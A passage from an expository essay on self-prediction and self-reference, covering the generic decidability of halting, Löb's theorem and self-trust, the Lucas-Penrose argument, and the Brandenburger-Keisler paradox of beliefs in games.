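Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) give the most striking support for this hope in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*. They describe a fast algorithm for Turing machines whose tape has a left edge but extends forever to the right. The share of such machines with *n* states for which the algorithm correctly decides halting approaches 100% as *n* grows.

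The algorithm runs each machine for at most *n* steps. In a randomly chosen machine with many states, nearly every early step leads to a state the machine has not used before, from which it is equally likely to move left or right. The machine therefore moves at random along the tape, and a random walk of this kind is certain to reach the edge eventually. The computation ends when the machine tries to move past the edge. Almost all large machines do this before they repeat a state, so they stop within the *n* steps that the algorithm runs.

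The result depends heavily on the tape having an edge. Hamkins and Miasnikov could not extend it to tapes that are infinite in both directions, and *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) still lists that question as open. About 13.5% of machines have no halt instruction and so are easy to predict on any tape, but that is far from 100%. Hamkins and Miasnikov find the dependence on the edge unsatisfactory, and observe that almost every C++ program would be trivial if programs with syntax errors counted as programs that do nothing. Valmari describes such cases as an anomaly stealing the result, because the theorem is true for a reason that has little to do with the difficulty of predicting programs.

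Bienvenu and colleagues, however, study other ways of writing programs, in languages that are nearly as compact as possible. In these languages, the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed amount longer than in any other language. Every algorithm for deciding which programs halt in such a language fails on a share of programs that stays above some positive number as the programs get longer, even if the algorithm can toss coins. This is because it takes about *n* bits to describe how many programs of length up to *n* halt. An algorithm that almost never failed would estimate this number so closely that the number could be described in fewer bits than it requires, which is impossible.

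Valmari gets a similar result by assuming a language in which, for any given program, a fixed share of all programs at every large size halt on exactly the same inputs as it does. For any tester, he builds a contrary program as in the textbook proof. The tester fails on all of that program's equivalents, and therefore on a fixed share of all programs. That share might be tiny, though, and Valmari could not determine whether C++ is a language of this kind. He also describes languages in which testers can have arbitrarily low failure rates on programs without input, because most long programs are short ones followed by text that the computer ignores.

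How rare the hard cases are therefore depends on how we write and count programs. Even a very low rate would not help Alice much if someone who wants her to be wrong chooses the program. Conflicts of interest can easily meet Scriven's condition for being contrary. A tax evader wants to hide money where the inspector won't look, and an attacker wants to strike the city that the defender has left unguarded. People can also interfere with predictions without wanting to create a paradox. Pavlovic and Pavlovic remark that most prophecies affect their own truth, and give the example of someone who becomes more likely to get rich by convincing others that he is already rich. Unlike an opponent, he wants the prediction to come true.

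This seems a good reply to the rarity objection where there is a real conflict of interest, but Bob needs access to the prediction as well as a motive to defy it. A burglar may want to be wherever the police don't expect him, but he can't use their patrol plan to choose a place if he has never seen the plan and can't work it out.

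## Why the believer cannot fully trust itself

A bystander can sometimes work out what Bob will do when Alice can't, even though both of them have read his program. Take Gödel's Bob, who searches Alice's theorems for "Bob never halts" and stops if he finds it. The bystander reasons like this:

1. Suppose Bob halts.
2. He halts only if he finds "Bob never halts" among Alice's theorems, so Alice proves that he never halts.
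3. Whatever Alice proves is true, so he never halts.
4. That contradicts the supposition, so Bob never halts.

Alice knows Bob's program, so she can prove line 2. But at line 3, the bystander assumes that she is sound. If she accepted that assumption, she would go on to prove line 4, which we have seen would lead her to contradict herself.

The bystander needs to assume only that Alice is consistent, which is a weaker assumption. If Bob halts, Alice proves that he never halts, and by checking the run she also proves that he does, so she is inconsistent. Fenner uses this to resolve the apparent paradox that we have proved a statement that has no proof. We have actually proved "If Alice is consistent, Bob never halts". An Alice who accepts ordinary arithmetic can prove that too, but she can't prove that she is consistent.

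She can also prove the converse. If she is inconsistent, she proves every statement, including the one Bob is looking for, so he finds it and halts. Alice can therefore prove that Bob halts if and only if she is inconsistent.

### Löb's theorem

To trust herself fully, Alice would have to accept, for every statement *P*, that if she proves *P*, then *P* is true. She can't accept this when *P* is "Bob never halts", but she might still be able to trust herself about other statements. For example, accepting it looks harmless when *P* is "red lights at noon".

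Self-trust is harmful because of Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955. By this theorem, if Alice proves "if I prove *P*, then *P*", she also proves *P*. So if she trusted herself about red, she would prove that red lights at noon, whatever the box was going to do. If she also trusted herself about green, she would prove that green lights at noon too.

In the proof, □*P* means "Alice proves *P*" and *P* → *Q* means "if *P*, then *Q*". (Strictly, □*P* contains a code number for *P* rather than *P* itself.) The proof requires Alice to have three properties.

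| Property | What it requires | Why Alice has it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | If Alice proves *P*, she also proves □*P*. | A proof is finite, so she can check it. |
| Joining | Alice proves □(*P* → *Q*) → (□*P* → □*Q*). | She can show that a proof of *P* → *Q*, a proof of *P* and a last line *Q* make a proof of *Q*. |
| Foresight | Alice proves □*P* → □□*P*. | She can prove that she has the recording property. |

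David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published an early version of these conditions in 1939, and Löb simplified them. Recording and joining are easy to prove for ordinary arithmetic, but proving foresight takes about a dozen tedious pages, according to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*.

Suppose Alice proves □*P* → *P*. The method that gave Bob his own text also gives a statement *S* that Alice can prove equivalent to □*S* → *P*. *S* amounts to "if Alice proves this statement, then *P*". She can then prove each of the following lines.

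| Line | Alice proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *S* → (□*S* → *P*) | how we built *S* |
| 2 | □(*S* → (□*S* → *P*)) | recording, from line 1 |
| 3 | □*S* → □(□*S* → *P*) | joining, from line 2 |
| 4 | □*S* → (□□*S* → □*P*) | joining, from line 3 |
| 5 | □*S* → □□*S* | foresight |
| 6 | □*S* → □*P* | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □*P* → *P* | the supposition |
| 8 | □*S* → *P* | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | *S* | line 8 is equivalent to *S* |
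| 10 | □*S* | recording, from line 9 |
| 11 | *P* | lines 8 and 10 |

The argument resembles a well-known fallacy called Curry's paradox, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* illustrates with the sentence "If this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists." We suppose that the sentence is true. Then if it is true, Santa Claus exists, and since we are supposing that it is true, he does. We have shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists.

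Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". This would normally stop the argument at line 6, because Alice can't in general infer *P* from "I prove *P*". Her self-trust allows this inference in line 7, which is the only line that uses her self-trust.

The theorem leaves her only a trivial kind of self-trust. If she has already proved *P*, she can prove "if I prove *P*, then *P*", because an "if" statement is true whenever its second part is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* contrasts this with knowledge. Nobody can know something false, so many logics of knowledge have "if I know *P*, then *P*" as an axiom. All the theorems of ordinary arithmetic are also true, but arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*" only for each *P* it has proved.

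### Proving one's own consistency

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we let *P* be the false statement 0 = 1. Alice is consistent exactly when she doesn't prove 0 = 1. Suppose she proves that she is consistent, meaning she proves "I do not prove 0 = 1". Then she can also prove "if I prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. By Löb's theorem, she proves 0 = 1, so she is inconsistent.

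Gödel announced this result at the end of his 1931 paper, long before Löb, and outlined a proof that uses Bob. Alice can prove that if she is consistent, Bob never halts. If she could also prove that she is consistent, she could prove that Bob never halts, which, as shown earlier, would make her inconsistent.

Fenner describes a program that searches Alice's theorems for a contradiction and halts if it finds one. If she is consistent, the program runs forever, but she can't prove that it does. The program is not a contrary reader, because it reads her theorems without reacting against them. So a program can defeat Alice without being designed to.

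Even if Alice could prove her own consistency, the proof would be worthless as evidence, because an inconsistent Alice proves everything, including that she is consistent. According to *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, the theorem matters because of its effect on Hilbert's plan. He had hoped to show that powerful theories such as set theory are consistent by using a much weaker theory about finite strings of symbols. If set theory can't prove its own consistency, a theory that proves less can't prove it either.

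As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the theorem is about what a given system can prove. Someone else with stronger axioms can still prove that Alice is consistent, though anyone who doubts Alice's consistency will probably doubt those axioms even more.

### A reader who waits for a proof

Löb's theorem also settles what happens with one kind of compliant reader, who does something only if Alice proves that he will.

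```
program Bob:
    h = the statement "Bob shows green"
    for each theorem on Alice's list:
        if the theorem is h: show green and stop
```

Two outcomes seem possible. If Alice proves *h*, Bob shows green and she is right. If she never proves it, Bob searches forever, and she is right not to have proved it because *h* is false. It isn't obvious which outcome occurs. The logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about a statement that amounts to "I am provable", which raises the same problem.

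Alice can see from Bob's program that if she proves *h*, he will find it and show green. So she proves "if I prove *h*, then *h*". By Löb's theorem she proves *h*, and Bob shows green. She needs no information about his motives and no sign that he has started to act. (Programs that read each other can use this result to cooperate, as we will see when we come to games.)

This doesn't conflict with our finding that the compliant Bob with two lights gave Alice no reason to prefer one prediction to the other, because that Bob reacts to both predictions. Suppose he shows whichever light she first proves he will show. If she could prove both "if I prove red, he shows red" and "if I prove green, he shows green", she would prove both colours by Löb's theorem, and she knows he shows only one. So a consistent Alice can't prove both conditionals. To prove that he will respond to a proof of "red", she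 would have to rule out having proved "green" earlier, and she would need her own consistency as a premise to do that. The Bob who waits for a proof of green is easier to predict because nothing else she proves affects him.

### From theorems to beliefs

So far, Alice's beliefs have been the theorems of a formal system. Most believers just hold some collection of beliefs and don't draw every conclusion from them. *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (Schwarz, 2025) applies Löb's theorem to believers of this kind.

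Alice is committed to *P* if *P* follows from her beliefs by ordinary arithmetic, whether or not she has noticed. Schwarz assumes that a program could list her beliefs and that they are consistent with arithmetic. Her commitments then form a consistent system of the kind Löb's theorem covers, with "I am committed to *P*" in place of "I prove *P*". So if she is committed to "if I am committed to *P*, then *P*", she is committed to *P*.

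If *P* is 0 = 1, the believer can't consistently believe that her beliefs don't commit her to 0 = 1. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses the example 1 + 1 = 3. Most people would say they believe that this equation doesn't follow from their mathematical beliefs, but the argument implies that if they do believe this, the equation does follow.

A real believer might escape this limit in several ways. The least comfortable is to hold contradictory mathematical beliefs already. Those beliefs commit her to every mathematical statement, so the theorem still applies but places no limit on what she can accept.

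She might also have beliefs that no program could list. Schwarz thinks this wouldn't save her if she were like Smullyan's "normal" visitor, who also believes that she believes something whenever she believes it. Philosophers call this habit positive introspection. Schwarz only sketches the proof, which seems to require that the believer also accept that she has the habit, because the foresight property has to be among her commitments. Positive introspection is a strong assumption to make about people, who often discover what they believe only when somebody asks.

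In April 2026, a commenter on Schwarz's post suggested another way out of the paradox. Suppose a woman's only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0, and she also believes that her mathematical beliefs are consistent. She is plainly not contradicting herself. Her second belief is about herself, and she can hold it without believing the long arithmetical statement that Schwarz's argument requires. Schwarz agreed that his argument has a gap here, though he still suspects that there is a real paradox.

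The commenter added that a person with finitely many beliefs has a mundane reason not to believe the arithmetical statement. Written out in the obvious way, the statement contains the code number of every arithmetical belief she has. Its own code number would then be larger than all of these, so the statement can't be one of her beliefs. Both he and Schwarz still found it odd that she can't even be committed to it.

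The gap seems to matter more for people than for programs. A program can obtain its own text, as Bob does, so it can state in arithmetic exactly what it will come to accept. If Alice is a program and recognises the text as hers, she can get from "my beliefs are consistent" to the arithmetic statement Löb's theorem forbids. A person has no such text, and may be able to trust herself more vaguely because she doesn't know precisely what she is trusting.

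### Do human minds escape?

Some philosophers, including J. R. Lucas (1961) in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, have argued that the human mind is not a machine. Lucas reasoned that any machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, so if it is consistent, there is a Gödel statement it can't produce. But we can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true, so we are not that machine.

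Lucas compares the dispute to a game. A defender of mechanism has to move first by specifying a particular machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then names a truth that the machine can't produce. If the defender adds this truth to the machine, Lucas finds another that the new machine can't produce. He argues that even a machine that adds its own Gödel statements automatically is still a definite machine with a Gödel statement of its own.

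The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, he also concluded that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics.

Lucas and Penrose put us in the position of the bystander, whose reasoning depends on trusting the machine. Gödel's argument shows only that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel statement is true, and the machine can prove that much itself. To conclude that the statement is true, we have to know that the machine is consistent. Lucas raises this problem himself and grants that at best we can say the machine is consistent "provided we are".

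That is a serious difficulty when the machine is supposed to be a model of Lucas. If he is the machine, he can't prove that it is consistent. If he claims to know that it is consistent because he knows that he is, he assumes what he set out to show, that he has an ability the machine lacks. Speaks (2018), in *Incompleteness and the possibility of AI*, asks whether knowing that arithmetic is consistent means that we can always know when a formal theory is. It seems not to, since we have spent centuries working with arithmetic, but nobody has yet written down everything a person would accept.

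Lucas defends the claim that we are consistent in several ways, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects. He regards people's contradictions as mistakes that they correct when they notice them, whereas a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything. He also suggests that we may have to assume our own consistency to think at all. The encyclopedia's answer is that the assumption might be false even if we need it. Hutton objected that the probability that we are inconsistent is above zero, so denying this amounts to claiming infallibility. Lucas (2003) concedes in his rejoinder, *This Gödel is killing me*, that we may not be entitled to assert our own consistency, but he thinks Hutton's statistical reasons have little to do with his argument.

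Paul Benacerraf made a different objection in 1967. Even if we are consistent, we may be machines too complicated for us ever to work out which ones we are, and then we couldn't write down our own Gödel statements. Lucas replies that other mathematicians and computers could help. That would help if the statement were too long for one person, but they would still have to identify the right machine.

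Schwarz doubts that we can reason coherently about what we know in the way Lucas requires. The problem arises with a statement *G* that is equivalent to "I do not know *G*". If I knew *G*, it would be true, so I wouldn't know it. Therefore I don't know *G*, and since that is equivalent to *G*, *G* is true. I have proved *G* from premises that I seem to know, yet I can't know it. This puzzle, the Knower paradox, doesn't assume that I am a machine. One response is to deny that following a proof from known premises always gives me knowledge of its conclusion. But Lucas assumes something very similar to what this denies when he says that we come to know a machine's Gödel statement by following Gödel's proof.

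C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas more simply in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). He complained that the argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", and he used a similar trick against Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula."

If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", he is inconsistent. If he is consistent, he cannot assert it, and it is true. Lucas is now in Alice's position, and the rest of us are bystanders who can consistently say that the sentence is true. He can still say "If I am consistent, that sentence is true", just as Alice can prove the corresponding statement about Bob.

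Anyone with a name can have a truth they can't assert, so Whiteley's sentence suggests that having one isn't a sign of being a machine. It doesn't show that Lucas is a machine. A bystander can assert the truth that Alice can't because the bystander is a different person. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports that philosophers have continued to argue over Whiteley's example.

### Trust in stages

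In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a more careful conclusion than Lucas. He argued that nobody can consistently claim that a definite set of axioms is certainly correct and also contains all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, but the axioms don't prove their own consistency. Krajewski (2020), a critic of both Lucas and Penrose, also accepts that we can't prove our own consistency.

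Alice can use this by trusting an earlier version of herself, as in Turing and Feferman's hierarchy. A more cautious hierarchy starts with ordinary arithmetic at stage 0, and each later stage adds only the axiom that the previous stage is consistent. At stage 1, Alice can prove that the Bob who reads stage 0 never halts. She can also rely on any stage 0 proof that a program never halts, even if she hasn't seen the proof. To rely on stage 0 proofs that a program does halt, she would need the stronger claim that stage 0 is sound.

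Stage 1 still can't prove its own consistency, and neither can stage ω (omega), which combines the axioms of all the finite stages. Stage ω can prove that stage 5, stage 5,000, or any other finite stage we name is consistent, but it can't prove the general statement that every finite stage is consistent. Any contradiction in stage ω's axioms would use only finitely many of them and would already appear at a finite stage, so proving the general statement would amount to proving its own consistency.

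Stage ω + 1 adds that claim, and the process continues. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* follows it up to the Church–Kleene ordinal, the first length of ordering that no program can describe, and the believer does not trust itself at any stage before that point.

This becomes a practical problem if Alice wants to hand her work to a successor. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* discusses a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff about agents that build other agents. Suppose the successor acts only after proving that the action will achieve Alice's goal. Alice can't foresee which action that will be, so she wants to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, she can't prove this about a successor that reasons exactly as she does, only about a weaker reasoner.

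The post proposes that Alice hold the belief in her own soundness outside her formal logic, with less than complete certainty, and test it against experience. A commenter objects that if this belief affects her reasoning, we can treat the logic and the belief together as a larger system. Alice then trusts anyone who uses the logic alone, but not anyone who also holds the belief, including herself. The objection seems right, at least until someone explains how the belief changes what she does without becoming one of her premises. (The discussion of repeated forecasts covers whether trust expressed in credences does better.)

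If Alice insists on proof, each successor must be at a lower stage than its predecessor. An Alice at stage 10 can hand over the work at most ten times before it reaches stage 0. Starting at stage ω doesn't let her hand it over indefinitely, because her first successor must be at some finite stage, which limits the number of handovers that remain.

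## Beliefs about beliefs that no model can contain

So far, Alice has run into trouble with programs that read her answers, statements about her own proofs and remarks addressed to her. Two people who merely have beliefs about each other face a similar limit, even if neither of them announces or computes anything. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, show that the following combination of beliefs is impossible (they call Alice "Ann"):

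> Alice believes that Bob assumes that Alice believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Bob's assumption is his strongest belief, the one that implies all his other beliefs.

Suppose Alice believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then his assumption looks right to her, so she doesn't believe it is wrong. If she doesn't believe it is wrong, then his assumption looks wrong to her, so she does believe it is wrong.

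Bob can consistently believe that Alice rejects whatever he believes. A contradiction arises only when Alice believes that Bob believes this about her.

This informal argument relies on Alice knowing her own beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler's formal proof uses only what each person believes about the other.

### Believing and assuming

A belief model has a set of states for Alice and a set of states for Bob. Alice's state determines which of Bob's states she considers possible, and Bob's state determines which of Alice's states he considers possible. In every state, each of them must consider at least one of the other's states possible. Each must also have at least one state in which they rule out at least one of the other's states.

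Alice believes a statement about Bob if it is true in every state of his that she considers possible. She assumes it if it is true in those states and no others. For example, if she considers only Bob's states 1 and 2 possible, she believes that he is in state 1, 2 or 3, but she assumes that he is in state 1 or 2. She has many beliefs but only one assumption, though she could word it in different ways.

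Bob's assumption is wrong if Alice's actual state is not among those he considers possible. So "Alice believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" means that in every state she considers possible for Bob, he has ruled out her actual state. We can call this statement *D*, for "diagonal".

### A model with a missing belief

In the simplest version of a model that Brandenburger and Keisler construct, Alice has three states, called Alice 1, Alice 2 and Alice 3. Bob has seven, one for each nonempty set of Alice's states he might consider possible. Bob 2 considers only Alice 2 possible, Bob 13 considers Alice 1 and Alice 3 possible, and so on. Alice 1 considers all seven Bobs possible, Alice 2 considers only Bob 123 possible, and Alice 3 considers only Bob 2 possible.

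| Statement | True of | Assumed by |
|---|---|---|
| Bob rules out nothing | Bob 123 | Alice 2 |
| Alice believes that Bob rules out nothing | Alice 2 | Bob 2 |
| Bob believes that Alice believes that Bob rules out nothing | Bob 2 | Alice 3 |
| *D*: Alice believes that Bob's assumption is wrong | Alice 3 | Bob 3 |
| Bob assumes *D* | Bob 3 | nobody |

*D* is false of Alice 1 and Alice 2, because each of them considers at least one Bob possible who considers her possible. Alice 3 considers only Bob 2 possible, and he does not consider her possible, so *D* is true of her. Bob 3 considers only Alice 3 possible, so he assumes *D*. Alice would have to be certain that Bob is Bob 3 to believe that he assumes *D*, and no Alice in the model is certain of that.

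We could try adding an Alice 4 who is certain that Bob is Bob 3. But Bob 3 considers only Alice 3 possible. Because he has ruled out Alice 4, *D* is true of her as well as of Alice 3, so he no longer assumes *D*. We could instead add a Bob 34, who considers Alice 4 possible, and make Alice 4 certain that Bob is Bob 34. Then *D* is false of Alice 4, so Bob 34 doesn't assume *D* either.

Every such repair fails, in any belief model. Suppose some Alice believes that Bob assumes *D*.

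1. If *D* is true of her, take any Bob she considers possible. He has ruled her out. But he assumes *D*, so he considers possible every Alice of whom *D* is true, including her.
2. If *D* is false of her, she considers possible some Bob who considers her possible. But he assumes *D*, so he considers possible only Alices of whom *D* is true. *D* is therefore true of her.

Both cases end in a contradiction, so no Alice believes that Bob assumes *D*.

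### The theorem

Brandenburger and Keisler call a belief model complete for a language if, whenever a statement in the language is true of one person in some state, there is a state in which the other person assumes it. "Complete" means something different for formal systems, so we use the term Abramsky and Zvesper prefer, "assumption-complete". The first-order language of a model describes who considers whom possible, using "not", "and", "or", "every state" and "some state", along with any other relations in the model. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no belief model is assumption-complete for its own first-order language.

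*D* belongs to that language. If *D* is true of some Alice but no Bob assumes it, the model has what Brandenburger and Keisler call a hole at *D*. If some Bob does assume *D*, then "Bob assumes *D*" is true of him but no Alice can believe it, so the model has a hole at that statement instead.

The model could avoid both holes only if *D* were never true. To show that *D* is sometimes true, suppose the model has no holes at the first three statements in the table. Then some Alice believes the third, that Bob believes that Alice believes that Bob rules out nothing. If *D* were false of her, she would consider possible some Bob who considered her possible. He believes that Alice believes that Bob rules out nothing, and since he considers this Alice possible, she must believe it. She considers him possible, so he does rule out nothing.

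He therefore considers every Alice possible, so every Alice believes that Bob rules out nothing. Unless the model has a hole at a trivially true statement, one of these Alices considers every Bob possible. Then no Bob rules out anything, which contradicts the definition of a belief model. So *D* is true of her after all, and every model has a hole at a trivially true statement or at one of the five in the table.

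Counting alone proves a weaker result. If Bob has *n* states, they form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, so Alice would need more states than Bob to assume every set, and Bob would need more than Alice. A similar argument covers infinite models. But if a language has only as many statements as there are whole numbers, counting doesn't rule out a state for each statement. Brandenburger and Keisler show that such a language has assumption-complete models with infinitely many states if it never mentions what Alice and Bob consider possible. The theorem therefore depends on Alice and Bob being able to describe each other's beliefs.

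### The diagonal, and languages without "not"

Although the argument involves two people, we can draw it as a table for Alice alone. Each Alice has a row and a column, and an entry is "yes" if the Alice in the row considers possible some Bob who considers possible the Alice in the column. In the three-state model, the rows are "yes, yes, yes", "yes, yes, yes" and "no, yes, no". The diagonal is "yes, yes, no", and swapping "yes" and "no" gives "no, no, yes", which matches no row. These entries represent *D*, which is true only of Alice 3. An Alice who believed that Bob assumed *D* would have this row.

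Abramsky and Zvesper use this construction to reduce the paradox to Lawvere's theorem, and restate the paradox as a lemma about fixed points. Suppose that for every statement about Alice in some language, there is an Alice who believes that Bob assumes it. Then every rule the language can express for turning one truth value into another has a fixed point, a value that the rule leaves unchanged. "Not" has no fixed point, like Bob's "do the opposite", so a language that contains "not" and can describe the diagonal can't meet the condition. They also extend the argument to longer chains, such as "Alice believes that Carol believes that Bob assumes…".

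The lemma helps to explain why the impossibility result doesn't apply to some languages. Brandenburger and Keisler consider a language that has "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes", but no "not". They prove that it has assumption-complete models for any game in which each player's strategies can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. There the players can't express *D*, but they can express its opposite, that Alice considers possible a Bob who considers her possible. Abramsky and Zvesper attribute this exception to the theorem of Tarski and Knaster, which earlier gave us a fixed point for a Bob who never prints fewer numbers when the prediction grows.

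The hole also depends on requiring completeness for both players. In the three-state model, Bob has a state for every assumption he could make about Alice. In general, either player can have a state for every assumption about the other, as long as the other player isn't required to have the same.

Another option is to keep the problematic belief and change the logic or the set theory. *Some non-classical approaches to the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox* (2015) gives some models that use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement, and others that use a theory in which sets can contain themselves. Restricting what the players can express is probably easier for anyone who wants an ordinary model of a game.

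### Weakening "assumes"

A natural objection is that "assumes" is too strong, because few people have one belief that implies all their others, and fewer still have a view about what that belief is for someone else.

If Bob merely believes *D*, the contradiction disappears, as a model with two Alices and two Bobs shows. Alice 1 is certain that Bob is Bob 1, and Alice 2 is certain that he is Bob 2. Bob 1 is certain that Alice is Alice 2, and Bob 2 is certain that she is Alice 1. The only Bob each Alice considers possible has ruled her out, so *D* is true of both Alices. Both Bobs therefore believe *D*, and both Alices believe that Bob believes it. Case 1 of the proof no longer works, because a Bob who believes *D* can rule out some Alices of whom it is true.

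This model also lets Alice believe anything that could be true of Bob. Any such statement is true of Bob 1 or Bob 2, so the matching Alice believes it. Likewise, Bob can believe anything that could be true of Alice. Brandenburger and Keisler use a similar pairing to build such models for any sets of strategies.

But this sort of completeness is easy to get, because everyone in the model is certain of everything about the other person. Alice can believe that Bob is in state 1 or 2 only by being certain which one he is in. If we want an Alice who believes just that and is otherwise undecided, we need "assumes". Brandenburger and Keisler left open whether a model can let players assume every statement built from "believes" alone.

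The difference also matters for the choice of logic. Ordinary modal logic, the usual logic of belief, can express what is true in all the states Bob considers possible, but not that he considers possible every state in which *D* is true. *Understanding the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox* (Pacuit, 2007) therefore uses separate operators for belief and assumption. It studies them first in neighbourhood models, which specify directly which statements a person believes, and then in hybrid logic, which adds names for individual states.

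The objection has good replies. If a model represents belief by the states a person considers possible, everyone in it automatically has an assumption, namely that the actual state is one of these. So anyone who rejects "assumes" as unrealistic should also doubt this very common way of modelling belief. Holliday and Pacuit (2016), in *Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions*, add that the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis have theories of belief which imply that everyone has a strongest belief.

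Holliday and Pacuit also produce the paradox without a strongest belief. Suppose Alice believes that the strangest proposition Bob believes is that she believes the strangest proposition he believes is false. The informal argument still works, and it would also work with his boldest or most interesting belief. But this version needs stronger assumptions about Alice, namely that her beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them, and that she is right about what she believes and doesn't believe. This seems to answer the worry about strongest beliefs by idealising Alice's knowledge of her own mind, an idealisation Brandenburger and Keisler's proof didn't need.

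*The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada, 2026) shows how little the original proof needs by comparing it with Moore's paradox. The paradox concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining." Alice can't know this, because she would have to believe that it is raining, which would make the sentence false. She can consistently believe it if, like Smullyan's peculiar visitor, she lacks positive introspection. But she can't believe "Bob assumes *D*" as long as her beliefs about him are consistent, however little she knows about herself.

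### Why game theorists want every belief

Game theorists need models of belief because a player's rational choice often depends on what the other player believes. *The Power of Paradox* (Brandenburger, 2001) illustrates this with the Centipede game. In a short version, Alice starts with a stack of $2 and a stack of $1. She can take the larger stack and leave Bob the other, or pass both to him, in which case an umpire adds $2 to the larger stack. Bob can then take $4 and leave her $1, or pass the stacks back, in which case the umpire adds $2 to the smaller one. Finally, Alice can take $4 and leave him $3, or pass again and get $3 while he gets $6.

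Backward induction solves the game from the end. At her last turn, Alice would take $4 rather than accept $3. Bob expects this, so he would take $4 on his turn rather than be left with $3. Alice expects that, so she takes $2 immediately. People in laboratory experiments don't play this way.

Players who pass need not be irrational. Passing at the start is best for Alice if she believes that Bob will pass too. Bob would have good reason to pass if he thought Alice was equally likely to take or pass at the end, because he would expect (3 + 6)/2 = $4.50 from passing and only $4 from taking. To derive backward induction, we therefore have to specify what the players believe about each other's rationality and about each other's beliefs.

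Brandenburger and Keisler cite two analyses that require a complete model to derive the backward-induction outcome. Suppose the model is incomplete and leaves out the beliefs that would make it rational for Alice to pass. If she unexpectedly passes, Bob can only conclude that she is irrational, and what he does next reflects that omission.

The theorem prevents either analysis from using every belief that first-order logic can express. Both avoid this problem by placing topological conditions on their models, which in effect restrict the players' language. Researchers have also used probabilities, instead of lists of possible states, to build models that contain all beliefs of a suitable kind. Brandenburger and Keisler attribute many of these successes to similar conditions, not to the use of probability itself.

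The restriction treats players and theorists unequally. A theorist can describe *D* and see that Bob 3 assumes it, much as a bystander can see that Gödel's Bob never halts, but no Alice in the model can believe it. Brandenburger and Keisler think it natural to let players reason with the theorist's own tools. If they can, there will be statements that players can think about but never assume.

Losing *D* may matter little in practice, since few players of Centipede will ever need to consider it. Losing "Alice is rational" or "Bob believes that Alice is rational" would be much worse. Brandenburger and Keisler left open whether some logic can express these statements, has complete models for every game, and still yields backward induction and the other standard solutions.

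## Whether full knowledge and more computing power would help

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew where everything in nature was and what forces were at work. If it could also analyse all this information, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Laplace assumed determinism, the thesis that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later.

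Suppose Alice is an intellect of this kind in a deterministic world. She knows the laws and the complete state of the world this morning, and she calculates as fast as she likes without mistakes. It seems that she can predict everything, including which light a contrary box will show at noon. But the box can be built in a deterministic world, and if Alice has to feed it her prediction, it seems that she can't be wrong and also can't be right. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

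Ismael compares this problem to the paradoxes of time travel. In a deterministic world, complete information about this morning settles what happens at noon, so feeding Alice's prediction to the box is like sending it news from the future, which the box then makes false. In an example from the philosopher John Earman, a rocket fires a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on, and a sensor turns the switch on when the probe arrives. The rocket therefore fires the probe only if it doesn't fire it. No possible history fits this description, so some part of it has to fail. The sensor might miss the probe. Something must also fail in Alice's case, and philosophers disagree about what.

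### Predictors inside and outside the world

Rummens and Cuypers reduce the paradox to a short equation. At 11:59 Alice must write down a prediction *P*, which is 0 or 1, and at noon Bob performs an action *A*, which is also 0 or 1. She succeeds if *P* = *A*. Their revelation condition is that Bob learns *P*. Their contrariness condition is that if Bob learns *P*, then *A* = not-*P*. Together, these conditions give *A* = not-*P*, so Alice succeeds only if

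*P* = not-*P*.

Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this. Learning more about how Bob works doesn't help her, because the equation stays the same.

Suppose Alice writes 0 whenever she can't find a solution. Everyone, including Alice, can then foresee that she will write 0 and Bob will do 1. She can't give the right answer, because if she wrote 1, Bob would do 0. As Rummens points out in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), she has then done the calculation and holds a correct prediction in her memory, but she can't reveal it without making it false. This is possible only if Bob reacts to what she writes and can't read her memory.

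Rummens and Cuypers call Alice an embedded predictor because she is part of the world she predicts. They contrast her with an external predictor, who is outside the universe and has no effect on it. Let *U* be the initial state of a deterministic universe. *U* fixes both Alice's prediction, *P* = *g*(*U*), and Bob's action, *A* = *h*(*U*). The external predictor makes a separate prediction, *Q*, so it can always work out *A* and set *Q* = *A*. Alice needs *P* = *A*, but *U* has already fixed both. This gives three equations in only two unknowns, *P* and *A*, so there may be no solution.

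Bob can't defy the external predictor. He would have to make his action *A* the opposite of its prediction *Q*, but since *Q* = *A*, that would require *A* = not-*A*.

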